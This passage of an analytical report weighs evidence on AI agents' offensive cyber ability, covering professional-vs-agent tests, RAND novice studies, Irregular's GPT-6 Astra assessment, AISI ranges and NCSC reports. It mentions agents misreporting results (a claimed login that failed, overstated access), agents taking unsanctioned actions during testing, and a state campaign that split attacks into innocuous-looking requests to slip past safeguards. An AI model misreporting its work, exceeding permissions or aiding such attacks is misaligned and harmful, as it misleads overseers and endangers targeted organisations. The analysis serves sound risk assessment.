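Lin and colleagues highlight that one version of the agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. That version came seventh. The version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost about as much per hour as they did. Both versions reported more false findings than most of the professionals, eight of whom submitted nothing invalid. In one case, an agent reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page.

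The scaffold made a large difference for these 2025 models. GPT-5 beat five professionals when run in ARTEMIS but only two when run in Codex. Incalmo, which had done very well on its own benchmark, stalled while exploring the network and found nothing.

Agents again had more trouble knowing where to look than carrying out an attack. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed, it found each one at least once. The strongest professionals tended to use a weakness to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. ARTEMIS placed second on a score that rewarded finding and exploiting weaknesses, not control of the network, so it was not necessarily the second-best intruder.

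The network was real, but the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Professional tests usually last one or two weeks. The best participant had studied the network before the official start. The ranking is based on ten people and a few agent runs, so it is too uncertain to support a general claim about how agents compare with professionals.

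### RAND's study of novices

RAND, a US research organisation, examined how much expertise an attacker needs. In its first study, novices and more technical users had eight hours to attempt CTF challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process got stuck.

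The conclusion about novices is plausible, but the second study did not test any novices. It compared people using chatbots with an agent that researchers had set up, and RAND acknowledges that installing and running Claude Code may still deter some people. In at least one case, a model benefited from progress that another model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues take this as a warning that real attackers could exploit incomplete repairs, but it also means that not every success was independent. The targets were puzzles without active defenders, and RAND calls for tests that include them.

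### Irregular and the meaning of "hardened"

The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks, multi-stage scenarios and attacks on real software and hardware:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation (short tasks) | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation (short tasks) | 85% | 100% |
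| Evasion (short tasks) | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware | 34 of 226 solved | 86 of 226 solved |

Sol and Astra looked almost equal on the short network tasks, but the multi-stage scenarios showed a much clearer difference between them. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while Astra succeeded in every completed run. This supports AISI's decision to test whole networks.

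The models hardly differed in evasion, the ability to avoid detection. Astra succeeded on about half of Irregular's evasion tasks, which doesn't conflict with its perfect record on Zero Energy because Zero Energy did not test evasion. The evasion figure comes from a small sample, since the suite of short tasks contained only 22 challenges across three areas.

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". It does not define "fully hardened targets", but may mean those in the most difficult category of its real-world tests, in which neither model solved any challenges. The real-world tests use current products with no planted weaknesses. In one case, Astra broke into part of a common browser while one protective layer was switched off. Under ordinary settings, Astra would have needed a second weakness to get past that layer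 and take over the whole browser.

For Zero Energy, "hardened" means that the network as a whole has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges. An attacker can take over such a network through a mistake in how its parts fit together, even if each product is sound. Zero Energy had missing updates, disabled protections and an accidental opening, so it may not have been fully hardened by Irregular's standard. The two results therefore do not contradict each other.

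OpenAI's Critical risk threshold also depends on the word "hardened". A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of end-to-end attack on "hardened targets" from a high-level goal. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold. That classification is consistent with Irregular's finding only if a target can be hardened without being fully hardened, and OpenAI's definition gives no criteria for either.

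## What range results imply for real networks

A range score measures how an agent performs on one simulated network under fixed conditions. Estimating the risk to a real company requires comparing its network with the range and judging whether each difference would help or hinder an attacker. AISI's results may overstate the risk in some respects and understate it in others.

### Why the results may overstate the risk

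The most important difference from real networks is that nobody responded to the attacks in AISI's ranges. Even a small chance of being stopped at each step compounds over a long attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an intruder at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, an agent that would otherwise always finish would finish about 19% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would finish only 3.4% of the time.

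An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying many targets. If each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a 3.4% success rate would mean about $4,900 per successful attack. That leaves out the consequences of getting caught, such as losing accounts and servers or alerting other potential victims. The calculation also assumes that someone is always monitoring the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so an attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would typically end on Saturday morning, and a company without weekend security staff might not notice until Monday.

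The agents were also not penalised for noise, meaning activity that sets off alerts, so their noise is weak evidence of how well they could hide. Irregular's evasion tests, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded about half the time, are more direct evidence that hiding is still a weakness. AI-driven attacks on real organisations are noisy too. The NCSC considers them easy to detect but warns that this could change if toolmakers prioritise stealth, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

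Network size is a less convincing objection. A large company network gives an attacker more to search, but it usually also contains old systems that are easier to attack than anything in Zero Energy. Even state-linked hackers often exploit known flaws that victims could have patched, according to the NCSC's annual review (described in Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The accidental foothold on Zero Energy was therefore not a very unrealistic advantage if the target is a badly maintained network. AISI has hardly tested initial access, which remains an obstacle in well-maintained networks.

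The NCSC drew a similar distinction in December 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks. It was most concerned about networks that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It cautioned that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

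Finally, AISI disabled the safeguards, so its results describe a model the public cannot use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also adds filters outside the model and sets stricter limits on accounts it considers high-risk. These measures protect against misuse of OpenAI's own products, but they help only while attackers lack an equally capable model without safeguards. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four to six months by AISI's figures, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. This objection is therefore much stronger for today's risk than for the risk a year from now.

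### Why they may understate it

AISI regards the Zero Energy result as a floor because a larger budget, a better scaffold or a human steering the agent could improve it. GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeded in every attempt on that range, so these changes could not raise its success rate there, but they could make its attacks faster or cheaper, or allow it to beat harder networks. The result can't show how much harder, because the model always solved the range.

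There is good evidence that larger token budgets would get agents further, since the newest models were still making progress on The Last Ones when their tokens ran out. A state or a criminal group could spend far more than AISI did, though with diminishing returns.

Better scaffolds are a weaker reason to expect agents to do better than they did in the tests. The Incalmo scaffold helped 2025 models a lot, but newer models need less help, so the gain for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra is probably smaller.

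Human guidance could matter most. On RangeBench, Kimi K3 completed more than three times as many attacks when given full information about its targets, and an experienced attacker could supply some of that information. Zorz points out that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Real attackers have no reason to leave the agent entirely alone, so completing an attack end to end without help is harder than what most real attacks would require of an agent.

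Evidence also suggests that some of the ability carries over to real products. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, including a common database system. In expert-led assessments, OpenAI saw the model build working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These tests examined individual products with nobody defending them, so they provide little evidence of how the model would perform inside a working company.

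The arguments on the two sides concern different questions, so they do not cancel out. The absence of defenders in the ranges matters for judging whether an attack on a closely watched network would succeed, while budgets, scaffolds and guidance affect how difficult a network an attacker could take on. GPT-6.2 Astra could be more capable than Zero Energy showed and still get caught in most well-monitored networks.

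### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Attacks on real organisations are another source of evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes the attacks as the first publicly documented state-backed campaign in which a frontier model was a core operator.

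People set the objectives and rough limits. The model then did most of the reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data collection, using familiar, freely available security tools. Each request looked like ordinary security work, which made the campaign hard to recognise from any single exchange. The attackers used a released model, so safeguards did not reliably prevent this kind of misuse in 2025.

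Operators also had to check the model's results, because it regularly overstated its success, reporting access it did not have or presenting public information as an important discovery. They had to test whether credentials worked and decide which findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the campaign. Irregular considered this need for checking one of the main remaining barriers to a fully autonomous attack. A year later, the Astra models worked on Zero Energy for many hours without help and reached the objective, so the barrier has probably become much lower for the best models.

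There is reason for caution because the account depends on Anthropic's own investigation, and a model provider can see what its model received and produced more easily than what happened inside the targets. When the model exaggerates, its own record is poor evidence of what it achieved. Irregular's analysis interprets Anthropic's report and adds no independent evidence from the victims, and the firm sells simulations of such attacks. The figure of 30 counts organisations targeted, not organisations breached. The account is good evidence that attackers can delegate much of an operation to a model, but much weaker evidence of how far the model would have got without them.

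### What the NCSC saw in autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then released fixes at record rates, but by late September attacks had not risen comparably, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin noted that experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws as fast as they were being discovered.

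Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Martin reports that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the NCSC thought standard security practices could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

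These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier ones compared attacks with a surge in the discovery of flaws, whereas the later one concerned attacks that used AI. AI-assisted attacks could increase partly because attackers use AI for work they would otherwise have done by hand. Martin gives no figure for the rise. Noisy attacks are also the easiest to notice, so the reported incidents may not be typical of all AI-assisted attacks.

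The rise doesn't confirm the Zero Energy result, because attackers were mostly using cheaper and weaker models against organisations that had neglected basic protections, whereas Zero Energy tested two of the strongest models on a network with much better security. Resold access may have given some attackers a more capable commercial model, but there is no sign they needed one. The closest comparison among AISI's tests is Kimi K3's single completion of The Last Ones, where an open-weight model took over a weakly defended network.

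The lack of reported attacks like the one on Zero Energy doesn't refute the result. OpenAI restricts the relevant abilities of the Astra models, and attackers who can get in through an old flaw have little reason to pay for original research. A better test would be what happens to well-protected organisations once attackers can freely use models of that strength.

According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, mostly by basic means. Muncaster reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) that in AISI's own incident in July, agents with permission to use the internet took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, though AISI believed these actions caused no real-world harm.

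### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker's agent gets clear feedback, because an attack either works or fails. Defenders often lack this feedback, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed attack may do the attacker very little harm, but a faulty patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. This problem appeared in the experiment where AI defenders stopped every attack but made all the servers on a larger network unreachable. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which removes much of the speed that AI offers. Chismon advised starting with low-risk tasks such as summarising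 threat intelligence, and judging further automation partly by how much damage a mistake could do and whether it could be reversed.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, warns that defenders may become unable to afford the best AI for everything they must protect, while attackers can still afford to use it on one part. Coverage matters because small risks add up across many systems. If a company has 40 systems connected to the internet and a 98% chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds a flaw, there is a 55% chance that at least one will remain open.

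The case that defenders gain more starts with their control of the network. In its annual review, published six weeks after Chismon's argument, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage". They own or operate the network, so they can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour. Attackers have to find their way through a system they don't control. They need only one way in, but they then have to complete every remaining step, and defenders can stop them at any of those steps.

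Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Horne reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin reports that DROMOS, a government project that began as a four-week pilot, used frontier AI on live government networks and found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. AISI tried several frontier models on its own systems, and every one found something worth fixing. AISI expected larger token budgets to uncover more.

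Defenders can largely avoid Chismon's objection by using an agent to attack a copy of their company's network, which gives them the same clear feedback an attacker gets without putting the live network at risk. At a median of $168 a run, the cost that worries CNAS would also be modest for many companies, at least for a network the size of Zero Energy. Fixing the weaknesses the agent finds may cost much more.

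Finding flaws helps only if the fixes reach the systems that need them. The NCSC observes that attackers often exploit flaws with available patches, which suggests that installation is the bottleneck, and a large number of new patches could make it worse. Chismon's view is therefore convincing for the near term, especially for automated responses to an attack in progress. The NCSC is optimistic about the longer term, but warns in its review that the defenders' advantage "is not a given" and requires investment. The UK government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents, but such systems have not yet been shown to act safely without close human supervision.

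### How the results affect decisions

OpenAI uses capability tests to decide how strictly to control a model. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity either by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real systems or by carrying out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, and it paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Its evidence included the browser and operating-system attacks, which are mainly relevant to the ability to exploit unknown flaws.

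The evidence on end-to-end attacks in AISI's December report supports the Critical rating for both Astra models because they developed a new attack on a hardened network from a high-level goal, as Thesis9 explains. This support is incomplete. The setup error gave the agents an advantage at the start, so the attack was not fully end-to-end, and how hardened the network was is open to dispute. Neither problem affects the evidence about unknown flaws, so OpenAI's rating does not depend on Zero Energy. Disabling the safeguards was appropriate for this purpose because the threshold concerns what a model can do.

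The rating affects who can use the model. OpenAI first limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it gave only approved security users a version that refuses fewer cyber requests, and it continued to monitor them. This should give defenders better tools than most attackers for a time, though OpenAI acknowledges that its checks can interrupt legitimate defensive work. If open-weight models catch up in 2027, as the NCSC expects, defenders will have only months to benefit.

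The NCSC used the same results to advise organisations that have no control over the models. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on the same day as AISI's findings, it argues that progress in frontier AI has changed the risk for every organisation. Risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date, according to KBY Technologies' account of the advice. The NCSC's first priority is for organisations to disconnect anything that does not need internet access and patch the rest within hours instead of days. The second is to replace or remove old internet-facing systems that they cannot patch or monitor, and to assume in the meantime that attackers may already have compromised them. The third is to strengthen the rest of the network with better login security, tested backups and incident response practice.

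Most of this advice would be sensible even if Zero Energy greatly overstated the risk, because it also protects against the cheaper models that attackers already use. The first priority addresses initial access, the stage that Zero Energy tested least, so the attacks reported in November support it more directly than the range result does. The demand to patch within hours is harder to meet because it leaves little time to test a fix, and Chismon warned in September that a bad patch can take down a company's systems.
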